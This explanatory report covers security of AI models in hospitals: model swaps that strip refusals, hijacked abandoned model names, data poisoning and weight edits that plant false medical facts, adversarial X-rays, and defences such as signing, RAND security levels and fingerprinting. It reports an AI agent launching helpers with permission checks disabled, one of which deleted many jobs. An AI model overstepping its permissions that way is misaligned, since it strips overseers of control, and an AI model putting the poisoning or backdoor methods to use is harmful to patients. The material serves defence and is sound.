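A customer who checked only whether the answers were still good would have missed the swap. Five or ten harmful test prompts would probably have revealed it if they had reached the affected deployment.

Prime Intellect keeps no log of requests, which protects customers' privacy but also prevents the company from checking past answers for harm. It found no evidence that the intruder recorded any requests. It contacted the affected customers and advised those who relied on the model's refusals to review their own records. The notice appeared on 19 November, nine days after the swap ended, and the page's code includes an instruction for search engines not to list it. Similar cases at other companies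 could easily stay out of public view.

Prime Intellect has not said how the intruder got in or what they wanted. The intruder may have wanted to run an unrestricted model on someone else's chips, as attackers do in LLMjacking.

How much a swap like this endangers patients depends on what the hospital uses the model for. A model that summarises referral letters rarely needs to refuse anything, but one that patients can write to needs to refuse some requests. Goh and colleagues describe a test that asks medical language models questions such as what dose of opioids would ensure that a patient becomes addicted. A safe model refuses to answer, but an abliterated one probably wouldn't. Prime Intellect doesn't mention any medical customers.

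The chest classifier has no refusals to remove, so an intruder who wanted to harm patients would have to make it miss a condition. Suppose the hospital tests it on 1,000 X-rays, 20 of which show a collapsed lung. The original model classifies 900 correctly, including 18 of those 20. If an altered version misses all 20 and is otherwise the same, its accuracy falls from 90% to 88.2%. On a new set of patients, chance could produce a drop that small. A better check is to rerun a fixed set of X-rays and compare each probability with the one the hospital recorded when it approved the model. Checking the model's digital signature can also catch a swapped file before it runs.

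### Abandoned model names

A hospital can also install an altered model without anyone breaking into its systems. Security researchers at Unit 42 illustrate this with an invented company, DentalAI, which publishes a model called toothfAIry on Hugging Face to find cavities in dental images. Developers build the model into diagnostic tools that download it by its full name, DentalAI/toothfAIry. DentalAI later deletes its account, and a stranger registers the freed name and uploads an altered model. Every tool that still requests DentalAI/toothfAIry then gets the stranger's version.

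In this story, the tools can't download the model between the deletion and the stranger's upload, so someone may notice. Unit 42 also describes a version without interruption. Another invented company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI and moves the models to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the tools keep working and nobody updates them. If DentalAI's old account is then deleted, a stranger can register the name, which breaks the redirect. The tools then load the stranger's altered model without an error message.

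The companies are fictional, but Unit 42 found the same weakness in Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which offered customers models under abandoned names. On each service, the researchers took over one of these names, uploaded a model with hidden code and deployed it, which gave them access to the machine running it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that requested models under names anyone could register.

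These tests showed that hidden code would run. Unit 42 doesn't describe a criminal using the method or a model giving wrong diagnoses. But an altered dental model wouldn't need hidden code to give wrong diagnoses. If only its weights had been changed, a scanner that looks for malicious software would find nothing.

Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now checks every day for models whose owners have disappeared and stops customers from deploying them. Developers can protect themselves by requesting one exact version of a model instead of whatever is currently under its name. The identifier for that version depends on its contents, so an altered model has a different identifier, and the download fails instead of delivering the altered model. A hospital can also keep its own copy of a model it has checked. Neither step helps if the model was already altered when the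 hospital chose it.

### Poisoned medical models

Someone can corrupt a model by poisoning its training data, which means adding false or misleading examples before the model is trained. Alber and colleagues tested this on medical language models in an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to their hospital, NYU Langone, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by adding AI-written medical misinformation.

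Researchers replaced one million of a model's 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%, according to the passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The attack took 2,000 fake articles, which cost $5 to generate. TechSpot reports that, for a version of Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens, the researchers estimated an attacker would need 40,000 articles costing less than $100.

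TechSpot also reports that, at the 0.001% level, over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a clean model is wrong, so the 4.8% increase, though modest, is more useful. If the increase is relative, a model that gave 100 harmful answers before the attack would give about 105 after it. The experiment is alarming mainly because the attack was cheap and hard to detect.

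The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the researchers used. This makes sense because an exam that covers all of medicine has few questions on any one topic. Goh and colleagues also say that early medical benchmarks such as MedQA mostly use exam-style questions with fixed answers, which test factual recall. A model could answer a question about a vaccine correctly and still repeat a false claim when writing advice. Goh and colleagues expect tests of longer clinical reasoning to expose more of these faults. That seems plausible, but a model poisoned on one narrow topic could still pass if none of the test cases involves that topic.

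Alber and colleagues had more success checking each of the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts such as drugs and diseases. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the harmful content and missed about one harmful passage in twelve.

An attacker can poison a model this way without breaking into anything. They can put false articles online, even in text invisible to human readers, and wait for a developer to collect them. But the attacker can't be sure that a developer will use the articles, or what the model will learn from them.

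Someone with the weights has much more control. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted false medical facts in a model by changing 1.1% of its weights, while its performance on other tasks stayed about the same. Other researchers had used similar editing to make PoisonGPT, a version of the open-weight model GPT-J that spread misinformation about chosen subjects. They put it on Hugging Face to show how easily someone could download such a model by mistake, according to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*.

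Theft can make tampering more dangerous. An intruder who can only upload files to a registry has to guess what would pass for the hospital's model. If they can also download the original, they can alter a copy on their own machines and check that it still scores well before replacing the approved version.

Researchers disagree about how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Alber and colleagues assumed that the number of fake articles must grow with the training data. Abtahi and colleagues conclude from other experiments that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can be enough regardless of the dataset's size, with attacks usually succeeding at least 60% of the time. The difference may come from the attacker's goal. Many of the attacks that need few examples train the model to react to a rare trigger, such as an odd phrase or a mark on an image, which no clean examples contradict, whereas a great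 deal of accurate text contradicts false claims about vaccines.

Hospital staff often have the access needed to add examples to a model's training data. Abtahi and colleagues imagine an insider who adds 250 altered images to a training set of a million. The model then misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. The hospital takes years to find out, partly because the errors resemble existing inequalities in care. For a similar attack on a pneumonia detector, they estimate that detection would take 6 to 12 months. These times are educated guesses because there are no real cases to measure.

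Further training may not repair a poisoned model. Goh and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which hidden behaviour survived the main kinds of safety training for language models. A hospital that fine-tunes a tampered open-weight model on its own records could therefore leave the fault in place while adding patients' data to the model.

### Images made to mislead the original

A thief can use a stolen copy of the hospital's classifier to attack the original without tampering with it. The thief can use the copy's weights to calculate how much each pixel of an X-ray affects the answer. Software can then change many pixels so slightly that the picture looks the same to a person, but the model gives a wrong answer. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Because the two models are identical, an X-ray that fools the copy will also fool the original if the hospital prepares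 its images in the same way as the thief.

Someone who copied the classifier by querying it has only a substitute with different weights. Their attack works only if images altered to fool the substitute also fool the original, which researchers call transfer. A 2022 study, *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier*, tested transfer on chest X-rays. The altered images cut the accuracy of the model used to make them from 91% to 8%. Such images reduced the accuracy of a different model trained on the same dataset from 87% to between 64% and 67%, depending on the method.

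Transfer was also limited in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a 2026 study of malaria detection in microscope images. The altered images reduced the first model's accuracy to zero. The target, a newer type of network, was still right 82% of the time even when the researchers allowed changes more than three times as large. A compressed version of the target for small devices scored 81%. Both versions were very vulnerable when the researchers used the target's own weights to calculate the changes, so the attacker's lack of those weights had protected them.

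Some substitutes would do better. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* explains that attacks transfer better between models with similar designs and training. Many hospitals start from the same few published networks, so a thief who guessed that the chest classifier began as ResNet-50 could build the substitute from the same network.

A thief may not even need X-rays to attack the chest classifier. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* used ordinary photographs to calculate a single pattern that made classifiers give wrong answers when it was added to many different medical images. The attack worked on networks first trained on everyday pictures and then adapted to skin lesions, eye scans or chest X-rays. The chest classifier was trained in the same way, so if its weights had leaked, protecting the hospital's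 X-rays would not be enough to prevent this attack.

It is less clear who would have a reason to use a stolen model this way. A dishonest clinic that wants to cheat an insurer can bill for an X-ray that nobody took, submit another patient's image or write a false report, all without a stolen model. Someone who can alter images in the hospital's archive could also swap two patients' scans, which would mislead the radiologist as well as the software. Another method that doesn't require the model's weights is to hide written instructions in images. Goh and colleagues describe research in which such instructions made language models much worse at detecting malignant lesions.

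Altered images would be most useful to a fraudster where software makes a decision alone. If an insurer automatically approved claims whenever the classifier found pneumonia, a clinic could submit a patient's own X-ray with a few faint changes that made the classifier find it. An auditor would see that the image matched the patient's earlier X-rays, and a radiologist who saw healthy lungs might blame the software.

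A radiologist should still see a collapsed lung despite the tiny changes that fool the classifier. But the patient can be harmed if the classifier sets the order in which the radiologist reads X-rays. If 60 X-rays are waiting and the radiologist reads 20 an hour, an X-ray marked normal instead of urgent waits three hours rather than a few minutes. A swapped or poisoned model could cause the same delay for many patients instead of one.

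### When the hospital has to switch the model off

After a break-in, the hospital may not know whether the intruder changed the classifier. It can keep using a model that might be altered, or withdraw it until it is proved unaltered. Checking could take minutes if the hospital can compare the model with a trusted record of the approved file. Without one, the team might have to retest or even retrain the model, and an intruder with months of access could have altered the older versions too. Ransomware such as JadePuffer, which encrypts model files, would also make the classifier unusable.

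There is little direct evidence on how losing an AI model affects a hospital's patients, but there is good evidence on larger outages. Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay studied ransomware attacks on US hospitals using records from Medicare, the public insurance for older people. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the number of patients treated fell by 17% to 24% in the first week, and hospitals recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in the hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34% to 38%. SecureWorld (2024), covering an earlier version of the study, described the increase as going from about three deaths per 100 patients to four.

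This evidence is fairly strong because it focuses on patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began. During an attack, ambulances may take the sickest people elsewhere, so new arrivals aren't comparable with the usual ones. Patients admitted earlier couldn't have chosen the hospital with the attack in mind. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, an earlier version of the study, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay identified 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They compared these hospitals with others in the same state, leaving out close neighbours that might have received diverted patients. The published study's appendix also includes a comparison with hospitals attacked at least five weeks later, which helps rule out the possibility that attackers pick worse hospitals.

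The effect on deaths was largest in the most severe attacks and among Black patients. Many other attacks reportedly caused little or no disruption.

British evidence from the 2017 WannaCry attack is similar but weaker. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that affected hospitals scored 7.3 points higher on a mortality index that year. But the disruption lasted only days and the index covers the whole year, so the attack is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Hospitals with outdated computers were more exposed to WannaCry, and they may have had other problems that affected patients.

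These figures, including the 34% to 38% increase in deaths, are a poor guide to the harm from losing one diagnostic aid. A severe ransomware attack can leave staff without patient records, scans, drug-dispensing machines and monitors at once. If a hospital withdraws only its chest classifier, the X-ray machines still work and radiologists can still read the images. The likely harm is delay. In the example of the 60 waiting X-rays, an urgent case would go back to waiting its turn.

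A closer comparison is the June 2024 attack on Synnovis, a company that carries out blood tests for hospitals in London. The hospitals stayed open but lost normal access to one diagnostic service. A patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the disruption, and the hospital trust's investigation found that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors (The Record, *Ransomware attack contributed to patient’s death, says Britain’s NHS*). Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) calls this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death.

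Even this comparison exaggerates the danger of losing the classifier, because a doctor can read an X-ray without software but can't measure a patient's potassium by looking at them. The difference is smaller if the hospital depends on the model. A department that employs fewer radiologists because software sorts the normal X-rays would have a growing backlog from the first day. A night shift that relies on the classifier to decide whom to wake could miss an emergency until morning. Hospitals can prepare by practising without the model and keeping enough staff to manage if it is withdrawn.

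Clinicians also limit the harm from a tampered model that stays in use, if they check its work carefully. Goh and colleagues recommend that a person approve any important action, such as a change to a patient's medication. But a doctor who has seen the classifier be right for a year may look less carefully at an X-ray it marks normal. A hospital with enough radiologists is therefore usually safer withdrawing a suspect model, because a delay is easier to notice and manage than a wrong answer that everyone trusts.

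The choice is harder when many hospitals use the same model. During the ransomware attacks in the American study, nearby hospitals took in most of the patients the affected ones couldn't treat, and McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths there. But the extra patients can still strain nearby hospitals. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (*Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, 2023) studied two emergency departments near a group of hospitals that was under attack for a month. Visits rose from 6,114 in the period before the attack to 7,039 during the attack and recovery, waiting times grew, and more people left without seeing a doctor.

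Abtahi and colleagues estimate that one compromised supplier could affect 50 to 200 institutions. If a manufacturer had to withdraw a tampered model everywhere, neighbouring hospitals would lose it on the same day. They could still take and read X-rays, but none would have spare radiologists to lend each other.

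## Protecting the weights

A hospital that suspects tampering can keep using its chest classifier if it can prove that nobody has changed the file. Model signing can provide that proof, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model. Preventing theft takes other protections, and owners need to combine several because each has weaknesses.

### Fewer copies and narrower permissions

The cheapest protection is to delete copies that nobody needs. RAND considers it critical to keep the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other protections depend on it. For example, an owner can't restrict access to a checkpoint they have forgotten on an old training machine.

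Narrow permissions limit what a thief gets from one stolen account. If the hospital's training job can read only its own checkpoints, an intruder who hijacks it can't copy a research group's models from the same store. But some people need access to the weights, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many should have it. Some thought weights couldn't be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable.

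RAND suggests easing this conflict by giving staff software that lets them run or fine-tune a model but makes the file hard to copy. The permissions behind the software must also be narrow, or a thief can bypass it, as researchers did when they downloaded adapters from Vertex AI.

Outdated instructions can also undo careful permissions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's document by the security blog ai.rud.is, describes an incident on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions caused an AI agent to start helper agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the helpers only because of the deletion.

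### Credentials that expire

A token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in old code a month later. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists an hourly login for privileged cloud accounts among its ten protections for weights. Copying a trillion-parameter model at one gigabit per second takes about 2.2 hours, so a thief might have to renew the stolen access twice. Copying the chest classifier takes less than a second, so a one-hour limit would not stop a thief who has working access.

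Expiry also fails if the intruder controls the machine that receives the new tokens. At Hugging Face, the intruder obtained the key for signing internal tokens and could sign its own. Anthropic therefore also rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. A thief then has to work from inside the company's network, where monitoring is more likely to detect them.

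### Approval by two people

Anthropic listed two-person authorisation among its protections in May 2025. An employee who wants access to the weights needs a colleague's approval, so a thief can't get them by bribing one engineer or stealing one laptop.

The approver has to pay attention, though. Anthropic's staff review commands written by its coding agent, and the company's February report describes this review as weak against even simple deception, probably because almost every command is harmless and reviewers become careless. Approval for copying weights is likely to work better if requests are rare.

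Two-person approval also doesn't suit automated jobs. A server that restarts overnight has to load the classifier without waiting for two people to approve it, so its service account needs standing permission. An intruder who takes over the server can use that permission without anyone's approval.

### Encryption and the place of the key

Encryption at rest means storing the file in scrambled form, so that anyone who copies it also needs the key to use it. This protects the weights on a stolen backup or a lost disk. It also protects them when the hospital sells an X-ray machine with the classifier still on its disk, provided the hospital destroys every copy of the key.

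Encryption offers little protection if the key is in the same folder as the model. RAND recommends keeping all keys in a key management system, a separate service that controls access to them. But this doesn't protect the decrypted weights in a running server's memory. Encrypting stored weights doesn't stop ransomware either, because a program like JadePuffer can encrypt files that are already encrypted.

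### Model signing

Signing lets a machine check that a model is the one the hospital approved. It works like this:

1. The team runs the approved file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a hash. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to make a different file with the same one.
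2. Signing software uses the hash and a private key, which only the hospital's signing service holds, to calculate a signature.
3. The team stores the signature with the model and installs the matching public key on the hospital server and the X-ray machines. The public key can check signatures but can't create them.
4. Before loading the model, each machine calculates the file's hash again and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If they don't match, the machine refuses to load the model and alerts the staff.

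Signing only the weights isn't enough. An intruder could make the model's answers worse without touching the weights by changing the brightness settings used to prepare each X-ray. The team should hash the weights, code and configuration files separately and sign the complete list of hashes.

Signing a model stops substitution because an intruder who replaces the model can't produce a valid signature without the private key. It would also stop a stranger who had taken over an abandoned model name. But signing leaves the weights readable, so a thief can copy the file and run it with software that ignores the signature.

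An intruder who fully controls the hospital server can switch off the signature check or install a different public key. If the machine doesn't also check the version number, they might restore an older version with a known fault, since its signature is still valid. A valid signature proves only who approved the file, so if someone poisoned the training data before approval, the hospital will sign the poisoned model.

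Anthropic is working on a check that continues after a model loads. An October 2026 update to its safety roadmap describes a prototype that verifies whether its live service's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which could detect a model that someone had swapped in memory. The company also began signing all the tokens that move through its internal systems, and this has revealed one rare, harmless fault.

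### Isolated networks

An air-gapped network has no connection to any outside network, so a thief needs an insider, physical access or a way to carry data across the gap. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes this design for models that the most capable states might target. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators.

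Inside the isolated network, the weights would stay in more restricted areas called weight enclaves. Only signed and tested code could run there, and a physical limit on outgoing data would make theft slow even if other defences failed. Each enclave would occupy a single building. Encrypted links would connect the wider network's sites. Each link would use two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one wouldn't expose the traffic.

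An air gap doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive, and engineers still have to bring in software and data from outside. RAND lists digital attacks on isolated networks among the ways to steal weights. Isolation also conflicts with selling the model, because customers need a connection to it. The Task Force therefore designed the network mainly for companies' internal research.

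### Confidential computing

Confidential computing aims to protect weights while a model runs. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory that the machine's ordinary operating system can't read. It hashes the software loaded there and signs a report of the result with a key built into the chip. A key server checks the report, a step called attestation, and releases the decryption key for the weights only if the hash matches approved software. The encrypted weights then enter the protected area, where the processor decrypts them.

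Confidential computing runs the model in a hardware-protected part of the machine, so in principle neither an intruder who controls the rest of the machine nor the cloud company's administrator can read the weights. The experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that this was an important next step, though RAND considered the technology not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

Attestation confirms which software is running but doesn't show that the software is safe. If the approved software had a flaw like the ones in Triton, an intruder could exploit it after the key arrived. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that a program may allow several calculations that are harmless individually but together reveal the weights, and current AI chips don't prevent this.

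Researchers have also attacked the hardware. In the TEE.fail attack of October 2025, they placed a device that cost less than $1,000 to build between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign reports proving which software they are running. An attacker with such a key can forge a report and receive weights on an unprotected machine. The researchers also used the stolen keys to bypass the protection on NVIDIA's AI chips. On AMD processors, they recovered signing keys from software running in protected memory, but not the processor's own keys for signing reports.

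Unlike TEE.fail, the StackWarp attack on AMD processors doesn't require physical access to a server. StackWarp, which became public in January 2026, allowed someone who already controlled a machine to interfere with software in its protected memory. AMD has released a fix.

These attacks weaken confidential computing but do not make it useless. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the manufacturers' security promises exclude physical attacks, so the chips were never meant to withstand a break-in at a data centre. The chips still make theft harder for a remote intruder, but they offer less protection in a device whose owner has plenty of time to take it apart.

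### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study gave companies and governments a common way to discuss how much protection is enough. It sorts 38 ways to steal weights into nine groups. The methods range from stolen passwords and unpatched software to bribery, eavesdropping on electronic emissions and military takeover of a building. One uses a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

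The study also divides attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defines a security level (SL) for each. A system at SL3, for example, should withstand the first three classes.

| Level | Attackers it should usually withstand | Some of the measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | A second factor at login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security tests |
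| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, copy-resistant software |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

To build the levels, RAND asked experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. They scored each combination from 1 to 5. RAND then generally assigned a defence to the lowest level at which the method it countered scored above 1. The scores are rough summaries of opinion, since some experts gave only comments or ranges.

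The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. For SL4 and SL5, their views ranged from thinking SL3 would stop everyone to thinking no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are therefore much less certain than the scale makes them look.

A system's security level also depends on its weakest part, so strong encryption doesn't make up for an unguarded backup or an engineer who takes bribes. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

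### Later standards

RAND has since applied the same approach to the methods used to build models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal these methods and defines five levels of protection for them. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so stealing them could save a competitor years of work.

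Technical secrets are harder to guard than weights because they exist in conversations, documents and people's memories. A limit on outgoing data won't stop an engineer from describing a technique over dinner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend dividing the information so that few people know all of it. Linwei Ding's theft from Google fits their work better than it fits the original study, since he took technical documents but no weights.

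The SL5 Task Force's draft, published in March 2026, turns RAND's top security level into more detailed requirements. It concentrates on those that need years of preparation, such as secure buildings and new chip features. In July, NIST published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which covers the computers, networks and storage inside AI data centres. It is based on NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers and leaves buildings, staff and suppliers to other projects.

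The European standards body ETSI has also published requirements for AI data centres and cloud platforms. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that the requirements include encryption of stored and transferred models, confidential computing and verifiable records of how developers trained a model. Those records could help a hospital check a supplier's claims about a model's origin.

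### Where the leading laboratories stand

No leading laboratory has shown publicly that it can reliably keep out a determined state attacker. Anthropic's February 2026 report says its protections cover most non-state attackers and explicitly excludes state programmes that target the company. According to ai.rud.is, the August report kept this exclusion and added that no leading AI developer currently meets the higher standard.

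Anthropic also excludes "sophisticated insiders", a broader group than the name suggests. The February report defines them as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. These are the employees best placed to steal a model. RAND's SL3 should withstand insiders, so Anthropic's stated goal appears to fall short of SL3 in this respect, even though several of its measures meet or exceed that level.

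Outsiders can't easily check how well the measures work. The August report lists ten controls, but the public version omits caveats about six of them and doesn't identify which six. The omissions may keep useful details from attackers, but they also prevent customers from judging the gaps.

Other companies' public documents reveal less about which attackers the companies can withstand. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its practices for models covered by the EU's AI Act. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework's security controls follow common standards such as ISO 27001, and that the framework recommends encrypting unreleased weights as they move between systems. Neither measure corresponds to a particular RAND level.

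Google DeepMind's framework refers to RAND's security levels. According to AI Lab Watch, a critic of AI companies' plans, the framework recommends about SL2 to SL4, depending on a model's abilities. AI Lab Watch complains that these recommendations lack detail. They apply to future models and don't show how secure the company's models are now.

Outside estimates put the industry at about SL3. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Task Force co-leader Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have begun work on SL4, while some were well behind. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* later described the leading companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. These are informed guesses rather than audits, and an average could hide large differences between companies.

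Suppliers can have weaker security than the laboratories. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw to get a key for querying Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview, ai.rud.is reports. The model was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors didn't reach the weights, so the incident is evidence about the control of access through suppliers rather than a failure of weight security.

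### Whether the top level is achievable

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. According to Thiergart and colleagues, it must withstand attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, up to $1 billion, and a state's existing spying network. Such attackers may know about software flaws that nobody else has found, and they can recruit staff or tamper with equipment before it reaches the data centre.

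Even if the defences worked, they might slow a company so much that it fell behind its competitors. Thiergart doubts that leading engineers would move to remote secure sites, and she considers US government clearances too slow for an industry with many foreign staff. The Task Force's draft would require large transfers between weight enclaves to travel on encrypted disks. This could rule out training one model across several sites, because the machines normally exchange data throughout training.

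In May 2026, Anthropic was also sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes of important systems under very strict security and tested how much the prototypes slowed its work. It had done little to add physical security to match, but it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. The prototypes are good evidence that some of the work can continue under isolation, but not that the company could keep out a state.

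One reply to the sceptics is that SL5, as RAND defines it, requires a system that could plausibly stop most top-priority operations, not perfect security. Thiergart argues that even partial progress would make attacks much more expensive. The Task Force doesn't expect companies to adopt every restriction now, but wants them to have the option by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5, since a single company can't supply everything that level needs.

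Spending that much is easiest to justify for an unreleased model that could automate AI research or help with a biological weapon, and harder to justify for a model that free alternatives will match within three months. Applying SL5 only to the most dangerous models would cost less, but companies would need to start work on the buildings and hardware before knowing exactly which models will need them.

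Companies may also underinvest in security because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares options for improving security, from voluntary cooperation to government enforcement. It rates enforced standards as the most likely to protect against state attackers, but also the most burdensome for companies. Shared requirements would at least reduce the advantage a competitor gains by skipping expensive precautions.

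### A workable set for a hospital

Criminals and insiders are the more likely attackers of a hospital's chest classifier, so the hospital doesn't need SL5. It should cover the basics of SL2 and add a few measures against insiders.

For a model it trained itself, the hospital can begin by reducing the eleven copies to four. It keeps the approved version in the registry and in one encrypted backup, whose key it stores elsewhere. It deletes the checkpoints from the training machine and leaves the weights out of the container image, so that the server fetches them from the registry. The X-ray machines send their images to the server instead of storing the classifier. The other two copies are on the server, one on disk and one in memory.

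The server's account should be able to read the approved model but not replace it, and the training job should have a separate account. A second person should approve any new version and any download to another machine. The server should connect only to the systems it needs, such as the image archive and the registry, with no general internet access. The hospital should sign each approved version and keep the signing key away from the training machine. Differential privacy during training can limit what a stolen copy reveals about patients.

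Goh and colleagues recommend access controls, secure storage and audit logs for models that a health system develops or fine-tunes. Someone has to review the logs and look especially for downloads to unfamiliar machines. Confidential computing is worth considering if the hospital rents a cloud server. It adds less protection on a server in the hospital's own locked room, where the same staff usually control both the machine and the keys.

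A hospital that buys a model depends more on the supplier's security. Goh and colleagues recommend that the hospital's IT security team check the model's origin and the results of tests for hidden behaviour, while a clinical committee oversees tests of its medical performance. If a model passes the security checks but then fails the clinical tests, they advise investigating further instead of simply rejecting it, because the failure could be a sign of sophisticated tampering. A new model should also start with a narrow task.

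Before buying, the hospital can ask the supplier:

- Where did the original model come from, and who changed it afterwards? Goh and colleagues want suppliers to provide a record that the hospital can verify.
- Who tested the model for hidden behaviour, and what did they test?
- Do the weights, code and settings have signatures, and does the device check them every time it loads the model?
- Which employees and subcontractors can reach the hospital's data or its private models, and does another employee have to approve that access?
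- Which of the hospital's systems will the supplier's credentials open, and how quickly can the hospital cancel them? At Fireworks, stolen credentials also gave access to customers' own storage.
- How soon will the supplier report a suspected break-in, and which logs will it provide? A hospital that hears only about confirmed damage may keep using an altered model for weeks.
- How quickly will security fixes reach the device, and can the hospital go back to an earlier approved version if a new one fails?

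The hospital should put the important answers in the contract, particularly the deadlines for reporting break-ins and delivering fixes. Before relying on the model, it should also test one answer itself by changing a harmless byte in a spare copy on a test machine and checking that the software refuses to load it.

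## Proving theft, and what the law requires

Model signing lets a hospital prove that nobody has altered its copy of the chest classifier. If another company starts selling a suspiciously similar classifier, the hospital has the harder task of proving that the company's model came from the hospital's. A model fingerprint can help. This is a measurable trait, natural or planted, that lets an owner recognise a copy.

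A fingerprint shows that two models are related, but not which came first or how the copy was taken. The accused company could claim that the hospital copied the model from the company. The hospital therefore also needs dated records, such as a signed hash from the day it approved the classifier and logs of who downloaded it.

### Comparing the weights

If the hospital has both files and the thief changed nothing, the files have the same hash, which is nearly conclusive evidence of copying. Fine-tuning changes the hash completely but usually changes most weights only slightly, so the files still resemble each other.

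*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) shows how to calculate the probability that two independently trained models would have this resemblance. Training starts from random numbers, so networks with separate starts should not match unit by unit. The test simulates versions of the models that would have been equally likely if their training had been independent, then measures how similar those versions are. If the real models were trained independently, they would be more similar than all of 999 simulated pairs only about once in 1,000 times.

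A thief can disguise a copy by reordering its units, which changes the file but not the model's answers. The paper has another test for such cases, which pairs units by how they respond to the same inputs. It gives no exact probability, but it reliably recognised related models in the experiments and can show which parts of a model someone copied. *SELF* (2025) instead compares summary numbers calculated from the weights. A Llama 2 model still matched its original after fine-tuning heavy enough to make it much worse, so fine-tuning a stolen copy enough to hide its origin would leave the thief with a model of little use.

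The chest classifier poses an extra problem because it started from the published ResNet-50 weights, as many competing classifiers do. A test for independent training could find two of them related even if neither hospital had copied the other. The hospital would need to subtract the published weights from both files and compare the differences that each model's own training produced.

Other methods compare the values inside two models as they process the same text. These can produce false matches. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven unrelated language models, and every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80 on a scale where 1 means identical. An earlier method treats only scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated. Replacing the trained weights with random ones lowered the average from 0.69 to 0.46, so training on similar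 material probably causes much of the resemblance. With the earlier method's settings, one model scored higher against an unrelated model (0.685) than against its own fine-tuned version (0.674), even after correction for a known bias in the score.

Tang and colleagues propose comparing how the values change from layer to layer. They report that this distinguishes related from unrelated models even after fine-tuning, merging and deliberate attempts to evade detection.

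All these methods need access to the suspect model's internals. An owner has this access if the thief publishes the weights or puts them in a phone app. Otherwise, the owner usually needs a court order to make the other side hand over the weights.

### Planted responses to secret inputs

An owner who plants a fingerprint in a model before it is stolen can later check a suspect model for it using only queries. The owner trains the model to give an unusual answer to a secret input, such as a meaningless phrase. If a suspect model gives the same answer, coincidence is unlikely. For the chest classifier, the secret inputs could be X-rays with an artificial pattern that the model is trained to label wrongly. The hospital would have to choose a pattern that could never appear in a real patient's image.

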